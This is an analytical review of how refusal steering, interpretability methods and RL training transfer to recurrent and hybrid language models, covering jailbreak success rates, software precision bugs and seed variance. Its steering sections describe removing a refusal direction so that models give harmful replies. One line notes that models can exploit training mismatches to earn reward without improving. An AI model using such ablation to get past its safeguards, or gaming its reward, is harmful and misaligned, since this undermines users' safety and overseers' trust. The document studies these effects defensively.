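Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied how an alignment technique's effect depends on where in the model it is applied. Earlier work had found that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan looked for such a direction in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6, the hybrid Zamba2, and two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed a steering vector in the usual way, from average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and scaled it to length one to get u. When a probe classified a new prompt as harmful, they added αu at several layers throughout the reply, where α is the steering strength.

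The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of replies that a separate safety model, Llama Guard, classified as harmful.

Researchers can compute u from a layer's output, F(h), or from the residual stream, h + F(h), after the layer has added that output. They can also add αu to either. Bosco and Srinivasan compared three combinations at the same strength, using 100 prompts for each.

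| Direction computed from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Without steering, the attack success rate on these jailbreaks was about 98% for both models. Steering broke Falcon-Mamba's text into repetition, which the judge counted as compliance, so its 100% rate overstates how often it gave harmful help. In a larger test of steering with a residual-stream direction, only 10.5% of Falcon-Mamba's replies to these prompts were coherent.

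Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that it matters where the direction is computed and not where it is added. The second half of that conclusion has less support than the table suggests. In Falcon-Mamba, a layer adds only its block output to the residual stream, so

h + (F(h) + αu) = (h + F(h)) + αu

and the two 6% results had to agree, as Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge. They confirm that the code works but are not evidence about place.

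Mistral provides a real test, because its attention output passes through a feed-forward layer before the end of the block. Its rates were 15% and 23%, a difference that is not statistically significant. But treating the two sets of replies as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −3 to 19 points, so a sizeable effect is still possible. At other strengths, the two places sometimes gave different results, in either direction.

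There is a plausible reason why a direction from the residual stream works less well. Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference between its two averages after layer L is also a sum:

r_L = r_0 + d_1 + d_2 + … + d_L

Here r_0 is the difference in the token embeddings, and d_i is the difference in layer i's fresh output. So r_L contains every difference between the two sets of prompts that any layer has written, including differences in topic and wording. Layer L's fresh output contributes only d_L.

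The residual-stream direction can still lower the attack success rate. Its 100% on Falcon-Mamba came at a strength of 4, which suited the fresh-output direction. At a strength of 2, it lowered the rate to 41%. That is far above the fresh-output direction's 5%, but tuning the strength reduced the difference from 95 points to 36. On Llama, weak steering with the residual-stream direction lowered the rate from 27.5% to 7.5% with fully coherent text, while the attention-output direction, added at the same place and strength, lowered it only to 20%. These results come from 40 prompts each, but they count against a general rule that the residual stream is the wrong place to compute a direction.

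A probe can work well at a place in the model where intervening has little effect on behavior. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe could detect harmful requests from the step size, which controls how much each token writes into the recurrent state. Its AUROC was 0.95 on prompts matched for wording. But replacing the step size with a constant left the model's refusal rate about the same.

### Results across the models

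For the main results, Bosco and Srinivasan computed and added the direction at each model's fresh output.

| Model | Place | Attack success without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Block output | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Attention output | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Time-mix output | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 | Attention output | 31.7% | 0.0% |
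| Zamba2 | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5.0% |

Steering only when a probe fired did not make the models refuse more harmless requests, because the probe rarely fired on them. When steered on every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 12%, and Zamba2, steered at its attention output, refused 99%. Much of the apparent success of an earlier version of the Zamba2 experiment came from the model refusing everything, because that version had no probe.

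The probe also accounted for much of the final version's effect. On Falcon-Mamba, sending a standard refusal message whenever the probe fired worked as well as steering. The results are therefore evidence that the direction influences refusal, and Bosco and Srinivasan do not present the method as a better defence.

The effect also depended on reply length. The main results used 64-token replies. At 256 tokens, steering Falcon-Mamba at the same strength gave an attack success rate of 17.5%, but only 10.5% of the replies were coherent. No tested strength both stopped the attacks and kept the text coherent.

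On two other kinds of jailbreak, the technique worked better on Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model, than on Mistral, a transformer. For one kind, attack success fell from 81.5% to 30.0% on Falcon-Mamba but rose from 63.5% to 78.0% on Mistral. For the other, it fell from 87.0% to 16.5% on Falcon-Mamba and from 96.5% to 81.5% on Mistral. If someone had developed the technique on Falcon-Mamba, these results might have suggested that it fails to transfer to transformers.

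### Rotating a direction from one model into another

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether a refusal direction from Llama works inside other models. Two models use unrelated coordinates, so a direction copied straight across means nothing. The researchers ran both models on the same prompts, standardised the activations, and found the rotation R that brought Llama's activations X closest to the other model's activations Y:

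minimise ‖RX − Y‖

They then applied R to Llama's refusal direction and removed the resulting direction from the second model's activations. If that direction controls refusal in the second model, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests. As a control, they did the same with a random direction made perpendicular to the second model's own refusal direction.

| Place | Harmful replies, no edit | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
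|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is strong because removing Llama's rotated direction had about the same effect as removing Falcon-Mamba's own (41.5%), while removing the random direction had almost none.

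Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation cannot create a refusal direction, because it preserves every length and angle. But a rotation can map any single direction to any other, and in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters. The constraint comes instead from having to align all the prompts with one rotation. Since the prompts included harmful and harmless requests, a good fit would tend to line up the difference between the two groups.

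Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts lowered the AUROC of a probe carried over from Llama to Falcon-Mamba from 1.00 to 0.33. Random mismatching presumably paired some harmful prompts with harmless ones, so shuffling only within each group would be a stricter control. A harder test left out one category of harm at a time. The rotated probe did worst on the same category as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, scoring 0.75 against 0.78. This suggests that the two models share more than a simple division between harmful and harmless.

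### Weaker evidence from RWKV-6 and Zamba2

On RWKV-6, even removing a random direction produced harmful replies to almost a third of requests, so much of the effect there may not be specific to refusal. The judge may have exaggerated this problem. Two people rated small samples of the replies, and among those they agreed on, they found harmful help in 17 of 28 (60.7%) after removal of the refusal direction and 1 of 17 (5.9%) after removal of the random one. The steering result on RWKV-6 is also weak, since the fall from 47.5% to 27.5% is a change from 19 to 11 of 40 prompts.

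The residual-stream result on RWKV-6 is hard to explain. Adding the refusal direction to the time-mix output, at a quarter of that output's average length, lowered attack success from 47.5% to 17.5%. Adding the same direction to the residual stream had no clear effect, even when the added vector was about 19 times as long. But the model adds its time-mix output to the residual stream, so both changes should reach the later layers. Either the place of addition matters a lot on RWKV-6, contrary to the general conclusion, or the code did not add the direction to the residual stream properly. Checking whether the residual-stream addition changed the next layer's activations would help decide between these explanations.

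Removing the refusal direction at Zamba2's Mamba output raised the rate of harmful replies to 93.3%. Removing it at the attention output raised the rate only from 8.9% to 16.7%, and the 95% interval overlaps the one for the random control. Had the researchers tested only the attention output, they might have concluded that the direction barely affects refusal in hybrids. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the effect was weaker there because attention appears in only 13 of Zamba2's 81 layers, but they did not test that explanation. Adding the direction, however, was easier at the attention output, so the right place can depend on whether a technique strengthens a behaviour or removes it.

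Another problem is that the probe on Zamba2's Mamba output fired on every harmless request written in the jailbreak's format, even after training meant to prevent this. Bosco and Srinivasan do not consider the probe usable because it could not distinguish a harmful request from an unusual prompt format.

### Other differences between the models

The researchers chose layers by probe accuracy on the Mamba models but used fixed bands of layers on the others, and they tried different strengths on each model. The models also came from different developers, with different pretraining data and post-training. They started with very different attack success rates, so Llama could improve by at most 25 points and Falcon-Mamba by 98. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each had only one safety-trained model at the 7B size.

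Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, shows how these differences could produce a false failure. A probe on the model's block output separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but steering never made the model refuse at any strength that kept its text coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to its light safety training, because the model rarely refused harmful requests even without steering. Zamba2 supports this explanation, because its recurrent layers are also Mamba-2 and steering them reduced attack success.

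These confounds limit how well the study can measure the size of any transfer gap. They matter less for comparisons within one model, such as the three combinations tested on Falcon-Mamba, because the training and data are the same for all three.

### A name stored one token late

The relevant token positions can also differ between architectures. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied how a Mamba model with 370 million parameters predicts the missing final name in a sentence. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office". In its second sentence, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the text stops after "to". The correct next word is "Lucas".

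*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) summarises earlier findings on how transformers do this task. At the final "to", certain attention components attend to the positions of the names and copy the right one. The natural place to look for information about "Lucas" is therefore the token "Lucas".

Researchers use patching to test a place in the model. They run the model on a second prompt with one name changed, save an activation from that run, and insert it into a run on the original prompt. If the model's answer moves towards the answer for the second prompt, that activation carried information about the name.

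In Mamba, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layer 39 of 48 was essential for the task. In each Mamba layer, the short convolution comes before the update to the recurrent state. Leaving out details, its output at token t is

c_t = w₀x_t + w₁x_(t−1) + w₂x_(t−2)

where x is the convolution's input and the w's are learned weights. In layer 39, the names mainly passed through the w₁ term. Information about "Isaac" therefore entered the recurrent state at the comma after his name.

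Suppose a researcher patches the state at the token "Isaac". The name has not yet entered the state, so the answer stays the same, and the researcher may conclude that layer 39 does not use the name or that patching fails on Mamba. Patching the state one token later does change the answer. The mistake is easy to miss because patching the input to layer 39 at "Isaac" also changes the answer. The convolution has not yet moved the name when it reaches that input.

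The shift also affects editing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the convolved activations one token after each name, then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. This made the model favour the new name more than 95% of the time. They left the activation at the name's own token unchanged, so the layer must depend little on it. They do not know why the shift occurs, and they studied only one model and one sentence pattern.

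In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues found a similar shift in small models trained from scratch to recall pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3. They replaced the relevant key (here, the first C) with a wrong one, then restored the original activations at one position to see whether the model recovered the correct answer. The figures are the average probability of that answer in the largest models.

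| Model | Original | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

These activations came from between the first and second layers. The attention model had stored the link between C and 3 at the 3, where the researchers expected it, but Mamba had not. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the convolution in the first layer had moved the information to the next key, F. The researchers found this when they looked inside that layer. Before then, Mamba had seemed to retrieve the answer without storing the link at any intermediate position. Removing the convolution made Mamba fail. On a second task, where linked items could be further apart, Mamba could learn without the convolution, and it then stored the link at the value. Where a model stores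 the link can therefore depend on the task and on one small component, as well as on the broad type of architecture.

### When is an adapted technique still the same technique?

Researchers who never adapt a technique may test it at a point in the model where it cannot work, but if they can change anything, they may end up with a new technique under an old name. Steering, for example, has changed over time. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes steering vectors that Subramani and colleagues developed for LSTMs in 2019. Those vectors were meant to make a model produce one exact sentence, whereas most current steering vectors are differences between averages and are meant to change a general behaviour.

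A reasonable test is whether the rule stays the same when the place changes. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso edited one token later but still followed the usual procedure of subtracting one average and adding another. Bosco and Srinivasan also kept the same kind of data, formula for the direction, and addition. Wang and Reid kept the Jacobian lens's original formula but replaced the residual stream with the recurrent state. In all three cases, a researcher could write down the rule and apply it to a new model before seeing any results.

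The evidence for transfer is weaker when the adaptation includes a trained component, because training can supply what did not transfer. Bosco and Srinivasan mapped directions between models with ridge regression, which can stretch and reshape a space as well as rotate it. After mapping, some random directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 to the second model's own refusal direction, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016. Fitting the map had partly built the second model's refusal direction into it, so a successful result with a mapped refusal direction could not show that the original direction had transferred. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore used rotations and made their random directions perpendicular to the refusal direction.

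Small technical choices can have the opposite effect. When the researchers fitted the rotation without first standardising the activations, Llama's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.68 to Falcon-Mamba's, and removing it hardly affected refusals. Standardising first raised the similarity to 0.998. This step seems legitimate because activations differ in scale between models, but a researcher who tries several versions until one works should also report the failures.

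Searching many places inflates results just as reporting the best layer does, even if nobody trains anything. Suppose steering does nothing and the true attack success rate is 50% wherever it is applied. If researchers try 20 places with 40 separate prompts each, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 35%, which they could report as a 15-point improvement. Testing the chosen place again on new prompts would expose the error. Running the same search with a random direction would also expose it, because the best result should be about as good.

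The transformer also needs a search for the best place to apply the technique. Bosco and Srinivasan steered Mistral and Falcon-Mamba with pushes scaled to the size of the activations at each place. At Falcon-Mamba's block output, this lowered attack success from 100% to 0%. In Mistral, the lowest attack success with coherent responses was 85% at the attention output and 0% at the feed-forward output. Falcon-Mamba's block has no exact counterpart in Mistral, so either comparison is defensible. The transfer gap is −85 points if the comparison uses Mistral's attention output, which suggests that the technique works far better on the recurrent model, but zero if it uses the feed-forward output.

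## How can immature software look like a failed technique?

Merrill and colleagues used vLLM, a popular program for generating text quickly, to evaluate the post-trained versions of Olmo Hybrid, the hybrid counterpart of the transformer Olmo 3. Scores fell sharply unless they changed two of vLLM's settings. One change turned off cascade attention, a shortcut for prompts that begin with the same text. The other, enforce-eager, turned off compilation, which merges a model's operations into faster ones.

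If a researcher had trained this model with DPO and tested it in vLLM with the default settings, the low scores would have looked like evidence that DPO works badly on hybrids, even if the trained weights were fine.

Measuring the gain D instead of the final score does not always remove the problem, because software errors can grow with the length of an answer. Suppose faulty code lowers a model's score by 2 points on 500-token answers and by 15 points on 8,000-token answers. If a technique teaches the model to reason at length, and its answers grow from 500 to 8,000 tokens, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as only 7.

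### Rounding errors in the recurrent state

The 32-bit number format FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps between two and three. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. If 100 tokens each add 0.003 to an entry in a recurrent state, the entry should rise from 1 to 1.3, but a program that rounds the state to BF16 after every token leaves it at 1.

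Attention is less exposed to this. A transformer rounds each token's key and value once, when it stores them, and later tokens read them without rewriting them. A recurrent layer rewrites its whole state at every token, so each rounding error carries over into the next update. If the layer multiplies its state by a decay factor a at each token, and every update adds an error of size δ in the same direction, the total error approaches

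δ / (1 − a)

The total error is 20δ when a is 0.95 and 1,000δ when a is 0.999. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the totals fall to about 3δ and 22δ. The layers with the longest memory therefore accumulate the most error.

The order of additions matters too. In BF16, (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 gives 1, but 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) gives 1.0078. Compilation often regroups operations, so two mathematically equivalent programs can give different results. In the vLLM code for Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues calculate two sets of gate values separately for this reason. According to a comment in the code, merging the calculations would change the rounding, and the difference would compound through the recurrent state.

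They suspect that compilation lowered Olmo Hybrid's scores in the same way. When they turned compilation back on but stored the recurrent state in FP32, the scores recovered to similar levels. This is good evidence that repeated rounding was part of the problem. It may not be the whole problem, because enforce-eager also turns off CUDA graphs, a separate way of speeding up the GPU, and the first setting concerned attention.

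### Speed, and what developers have fixed

The stable settings were slow. The table gives the number of tokens generated per second on a machine with eight GPUs.

| Context length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 2,164 | 1,510 | 1,690 | 1,247 |
| Olmo Hybrid, compiled | 3,077 | 2,736 | 1,876 | 1,422 |
| Olmo Hybrid, enforce-eager | 1,565 | 1,592 | 1,495 | 1,066 |

Enforce-eager reduced Olmo Hybrid's speed by about half at 4K and by about a quarter at 32K. (The text of the paper gives lower speeds with enforce-eager, including 654 at 32K, probably because the software improved between measurements.) Slow code can also distort a transfer test indirectly, because researchers with a fixed compute budget can try fewer settings on the slower model.

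Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo Hybrid's post-training, called open-source support for new architectures "horrific" in a March 2026 Interconnects post. He blamed underdeveloped kernels, the small programs that run a model's operations on a GPU, and expected the Gated DeltaNet models of the time to need another three to six months of work. He also estimated that reinforcement learning took more compute on the hybrid than on Olmo 3. However, in their paper's table, Merrill and colleagues now project that at 32K the hybrid needs 58,900 GPU-hours with enforce-eager, compared with 73,800 for Olmo 3, partly because the hybrid needs less memory and so fewer GPUs.

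Merrill and colleagues report that later changes to vLLM recovered much of the lost speed. In April, Lucchesi and Hu (2026) described in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* how they adapted a system that processes prompts on one machine and generates text on another. Its developers had designed it for models whose layers all store the same kind of memory. In August, vLLM (2026) reported a Gated DeltaNet kernel that ran up to 5.92 times as fast in isolated tests, although processing whole prompts on Qwen3.5 became only 1.13 times as fast.

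Developers have also worked on precision. vLLM now has an option for stochastic rounding in FP16, another 16-bit format. Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. In the BF16 example, it would turn 1.003 into 1.0078 about 38% of the time and into 1 otherwise, so the average would be right. New bugs also appear. Ai2's training code for Olmo Hybrid, by finbarrtimbers (2026), includes a patch for an error in how vLLM 0.18.0 handled the number formats of hybrid models' states.

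Most of these changes concern speed and features, and none of them guarantees that default settings now give correct scores. An update can also break older models. Merrill and colleagues found that version 5.0.0 of the transformers library, which researchers use to load and run models, broke RecurrentGemma and xLSTM, so they tested both on older versions. xLSTM was also the only model in their comparison that ran in FP32. Changing the library version moved every Olmo 3 score by less than 0.25 points, but this doesn't show how much it would matter for a recurrent model.

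### When training and generation disagree

Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to small numerical differences because it usually runs the same model in two programs. Fast generation code writes the answers, and separate training code works out how to change the weights. For each token, the algorithm uses the ratio

r = p_now / p_then

where p_then is the token's probability when the model wrote it and p_now is its probability under the current weights. Before the first update the weights are the same, so r should be 1. Suppose that the generation code gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training code gives it 0.26. Then r is 1.3. An algorithm that clips at 1.2 will not reinforce that token in a good answer, even though the model has not changed.

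*Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) calls this phantom clipping and reports that it stops training from converging. Some programs avoid it by calculating both probabilities in the training code. But the answers still come from a model slightly different from the one being trained, and the ratio no longer corrects for that difference.

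*MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) recommends that the two programs' log-probabilities agree to within 0.001, and warns that a model can exploit larger differences to earn reward without improving at the task. An error of 0.001 changes the probability of one token by only 0.1%, but if 1,000 tokens all had this error in the same direction, the probability of the whole answer would be wrong by a factor of 2.7.

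#### MiniMax-M1

The Chinese company MiniMax encountered this problem with M1, a hybrid of full attention and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model's reward stopped growing during reinforcement learning because the training and generation code gave different probabilities for the same tokens.

MiniMax had not seen this in smaller transformers, so linear attention was an obvious suspect. But when the researchers compared the programs layer by layer, they traced most of the error to very large activations in the output head, the final step that turns a vector into scores for possible next tokens. Transformers have an output head too. Calculating it in FP32 raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from somewhere above 0.9 to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise. If the researchers had given up after the first failed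 runs, they could have concluded that reinforcement learning does not work on hybrids. (M1 was also larger than the transformers that had trained normally, and unlike them it used mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Either difference might explain why the problem appeared in M1.)

A default setting caused further trouble. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient, the signal that tells a weight how to change, by its recent size plus a small constant ε. For a steady gradient g, the step is proportional to

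g / (g + ε)

Most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸ in a common training library, a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ produces about a millionth of the intended step. MiniMax lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁵, at which the same gradient produces 91% of the intended step.

The standard algorithm, GRPO, also failed to teach M1 to reason at length. MiniMax found that clipping removed rare but useful tokens such as "Wait" and "However", and that this problem was worse in the hybrid. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, limits the weight of each token without dropping any tokens. CISPO beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer, so the weakness in GRPO was not unique to hybrids.

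#### Errors that remain after the FP32 fix

M1's fix does not solve the whole problem for other hybrids. *The Three Horsemen of Numerical Divergence in Hybrid Models* describes small experiments on Olmo Hybrid. Over 1,000 tokens, using FP32 for the output head removed about a quarter of the difference between generation and training, and using it for the recurrent state removed about another quarter. Using it for both removed around 40%, and the best combination in a later test on eight prompts removed about 45%. Using FP32 for the head only during training helped less than using it for both training and generation, because training cannot restore precision lost during generation.

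More than half the difference therefore had other causes. Eight prompts are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result is a reason not to assume that one precision setting has fixed everything. Developers of training libraries have recognised the recurrent state as one source of error. A change proposed for NVIDIA's NeMo RL library, *Add mamba_ssm_cache_dtype vllm config to prevent logprob mismatch* (2025), sets the precision of the stored state.

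### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, a transformer with full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that efficient attention still had some way to go before it could beat full attention in a commercial system. Some people drew a stronger conclusion and took the release as proof that linear attention had failed.

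One reason was quality. An earlier MiniMax hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but clear weaknesses in reasoning over several steps appeared at larger scale. The other reasons concerned software. Linear attention was much more sensitive to low-precision storage, and it was hard to combine with two standard ways of saving time:

- Prefix caching reuses earlier work when a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one. Attention can reuse its stored keys and values up to any token, whereas a recurrent layer needs a saved copy of its state at a suitable point.
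- Speculative decoding uses a quick method to guess several tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. After a rejection, attention simply ignores the extra keys and values. As *ReplaySSM* explains, a recurrent state has already absorbed the rejected tokens and cannot remove them.

Both can cause errors as well as delays. If software restores the wrong state after a rejected guess, the model's later output depends on words that are not in the text.

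In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) argued that Sun's post was about readiness for commercial use and did not show a basic flaw in efficient attention. Scholak's team was building hybrids and had similar problems, and spent an afternoon looking for a combination of software versions that did not crash. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also treats the software problems as limits of current implementations.

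The replies sometimes confused different experiments. Scholak wrote that performance had dropped when MiniMax converted a full-attention model to Lightning Attention, but Sun's post says the conversion was to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that both versions scored 99 on a test of finding common words at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the full-attention version scored 90 and the sliding-window hybrid scored 72. Sliding-window layers have no recurrent state, so the hybrid's larger decline is not evidence about recurrence.

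MiniMax then reduced the computation attention needs without returning to recurrence. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. It divides earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores them quickly, and applies ordinary attention to the 16 with the best scores. They kept ordinary attention partly to reuse existing software and hardware. In a 109-billion-parameter model, the method performed about as well as the full attention it replaced. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), MiniMax-M3 uses it in 57 of 60 layers. In December 2026, MiniMax announced that M4 uses a newer version in all 68 attention layers.

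Software for recurrent layers has improved but still lags behind software for attention layers. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) notes that SGLang by default saves a recurrent state only once every 8,192 tokens. If two prompts share their first 8,000 tokens, there may be no saved state to reuse. These obstacles did not stop Moonshot from building Kimi K3 mostly from recurrent layers. MiniMax's decision is better evidence about engineering costs than about what recurrent layers can learn.

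### Tools that cannot see the state

Interpretability researchers need to read and change values in the middle of a model's calculation. They usually do this with hooks, which are functions that run whenever a named part of the model finishes and can record or replace its output.

The main libraries provide hooks in different ways. TransformerLens began with its own rewritten versions of transformer models, with labelled hooks throughout, a design that requires new code for each new architecture. nnsight and pyvene attach to models written in PyTorch, the most common programming library for neural networks. This makes it easier to load a recurrent model but does not guarantee access to its recurrent state.

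A fused kernel carries out several steps in one GPU program and keeps the intermediate values on the chip, where hooks can't access them. For example, a kernel for Gated DeltaNet might take in the keys, values and gates for a whole passage and return only the outputs and the final state, leaving researchers unable to access the state after the fiftieth token. They may then test steering only in the residual stream because their tools don't work anywhere else.

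A hook can also fail silently. Fast Mamba code often passes the short convolution's weights to a larger kernel that performs the convolution. The PyTorch module that holds those weights never runs, so a hook attached to it never fires. The researcher sees unchanged output and no error, and may conclude that the convolution does not matter. That would be a serious mistake in the model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, where the convolution moved each name to the next token. A LoRA matrix attached to a module that the kernel bypasses would also have no effect.

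### Checks that expose bugs

The most useful check is to compare the fast code with a slow, plain reference version that uses FP32 and updates the state one token at a time. vLLM includes a PyTorch version of Gated DeltaNet's operations, written for Intel's Gaudi chips, that avoids GPU-only kernels and uses FP32 by default. Code like this can be a starting point for a reference, and hooks can also reach its intermediate values.

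Both versions should read the same fixed text. If each generates its own, one different token can change the rest of the reply. If the two versions chose different tokens 0.5% of the time, only 37% of 200-token replies would match completely. On fixed text, researchers can plot the difference in next-token probabilities against position. A small, steady difference is probably ordinary rounding, and a growing one suggests errors accumulating in the state. A sudden jump suggests a bug, especially if it occurs where the code moves from one block of tokens to the next.

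Code that agrees with the reference can still be wrong, since both versions may contain the same mistake. Researchers should also confirm that the unmodified model reproduces its developers' published scores.

Prompts of different lengths need a separate test because software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to process them together. Attention can ignore padding with a mask, but a recurrent layer may write it into the state unless the code prevents this. The test is to run each prompt alone and then in a padded batch, which should give nearly the same result. Transformers can fail this test too. *Numerical Stability*, from the documentation for Bergson, a tool that computes gradients for individual training examples, traces inconsistent results in batches to fast attention code. Bergson checks for the problem and reports which precision settings fix it.

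Interventions need their own tests. Adding a zero vector, or replacing a recurrent state with an exact copy of itself, should leave the output unchanged. As a positive control for the hook, adding a large random vector should visibly change the next layer's activations. Prefix caching should be off during these tests because the model may otherwise reuse keys, values or states from a run without the intervention.

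For reinforcement learning, the time to check is the first training step, when the weights haven't changed yet and the ratio r should be close to 1 for almost every token. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* uses a similar test to confirm that a position-encoding bug in an image model has been fixed. At step 1, the measures of how far the model has moved should differ by only about 0.00003 between two versions of the code.

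If a technique still fails after these checks, researchers can repeat a small part of the experiment on the slow reference implementation. If the gain then rises close to the transformer's, most of the apparent transfer gap came from software. If it stays the same, rounding in the fast code is probably not the cause.

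## How much of a transfer gap is chance or measurement error?

Suppose researchers apply a technique to one transformer and one recurrent model and test each on 10,000 prompts. The test will measure precisely how those two models respond. But a claim about architecture covers every model the same training recipe could have produced, and the researchers have only one model of each architecture. A different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, would have produced different models and perhaps a different gap.

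More prompts cannot fix this. Let σ be the standard deviation of the technique's effect between training runs, and v the extra variance from testing on a limited sample of prompts. With n models per architecture, the typical chance error in the transfer gap (its standard error) is

√(2(σ² + v)/n)

as Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive for any two training methods. More prompts shrink only v, while more models shrink the whole error. The table assumes one model per architecture, a σ of 5 points, and pass-or-fail prompts with a success rate near 50%. It ignores error in the starting scores.

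| Prompts per model | Error from prompts alone | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.1 points |

If both models answer the same prompts, the table overstates the error from prompts, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for every model. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. On a sentiment test, 82% of the items were classified correctly by all 25 copies, and the variance between their scores was little more than a quarter of what would be expected from prompt sampling alone. When the models share prompts, researchers can use the spread between runs without adding v, but their conclusion then applies only to those prompts.

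### Several kinds of seed

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, takes the opposite view, that the choice of test items is the main source of uncertainty. It ran one model three times without retraining it, and the scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. That view is right for someone choosing between two finished models, who doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out, but it does not help with a claim about recurrence in general.

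Studies also use the word "seed" for different things. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) changed only the seed used to sample words during generation and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of 30 or 40 problems. Averaging scores from repeated tests of the same model reduces this noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed the fine-tuning seed, which set the starting LoRA matrices and the data order. The resulting variation was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected with its 1,000 test items.

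Changing the pretraining seed barely changes a model's average prediction error. For a model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation in loss of only 0.008. But models with nearly the same loss can behave differently. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but chance-corrected agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5. On four-option questions, that means two seeds pick the same answer about 63% of the time if their choices are spread evenly. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in loss and lower accuracy, so a researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a 20% chance of getting an outlier.

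The noise also depends heavily on the test. For the 25 BERT models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, which are closer to what alignment researchers study than these tasks are. Some biases were near zero with one fine-tuning seed and much stronger with another.

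Whether a transfer gap could be chance depends mostly on how much a technique's effect varies across random seeds, and few studies measure that. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured it by comparing 3-billion-parameter models that trained briefly on an artificial language before ordinary text with models that did not. Across three seeds, the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either that the method hurts or that it helps. The gains on two other tests were large with every seed, so the noise floor for one measure may be a poor guide to the noise floor for another.

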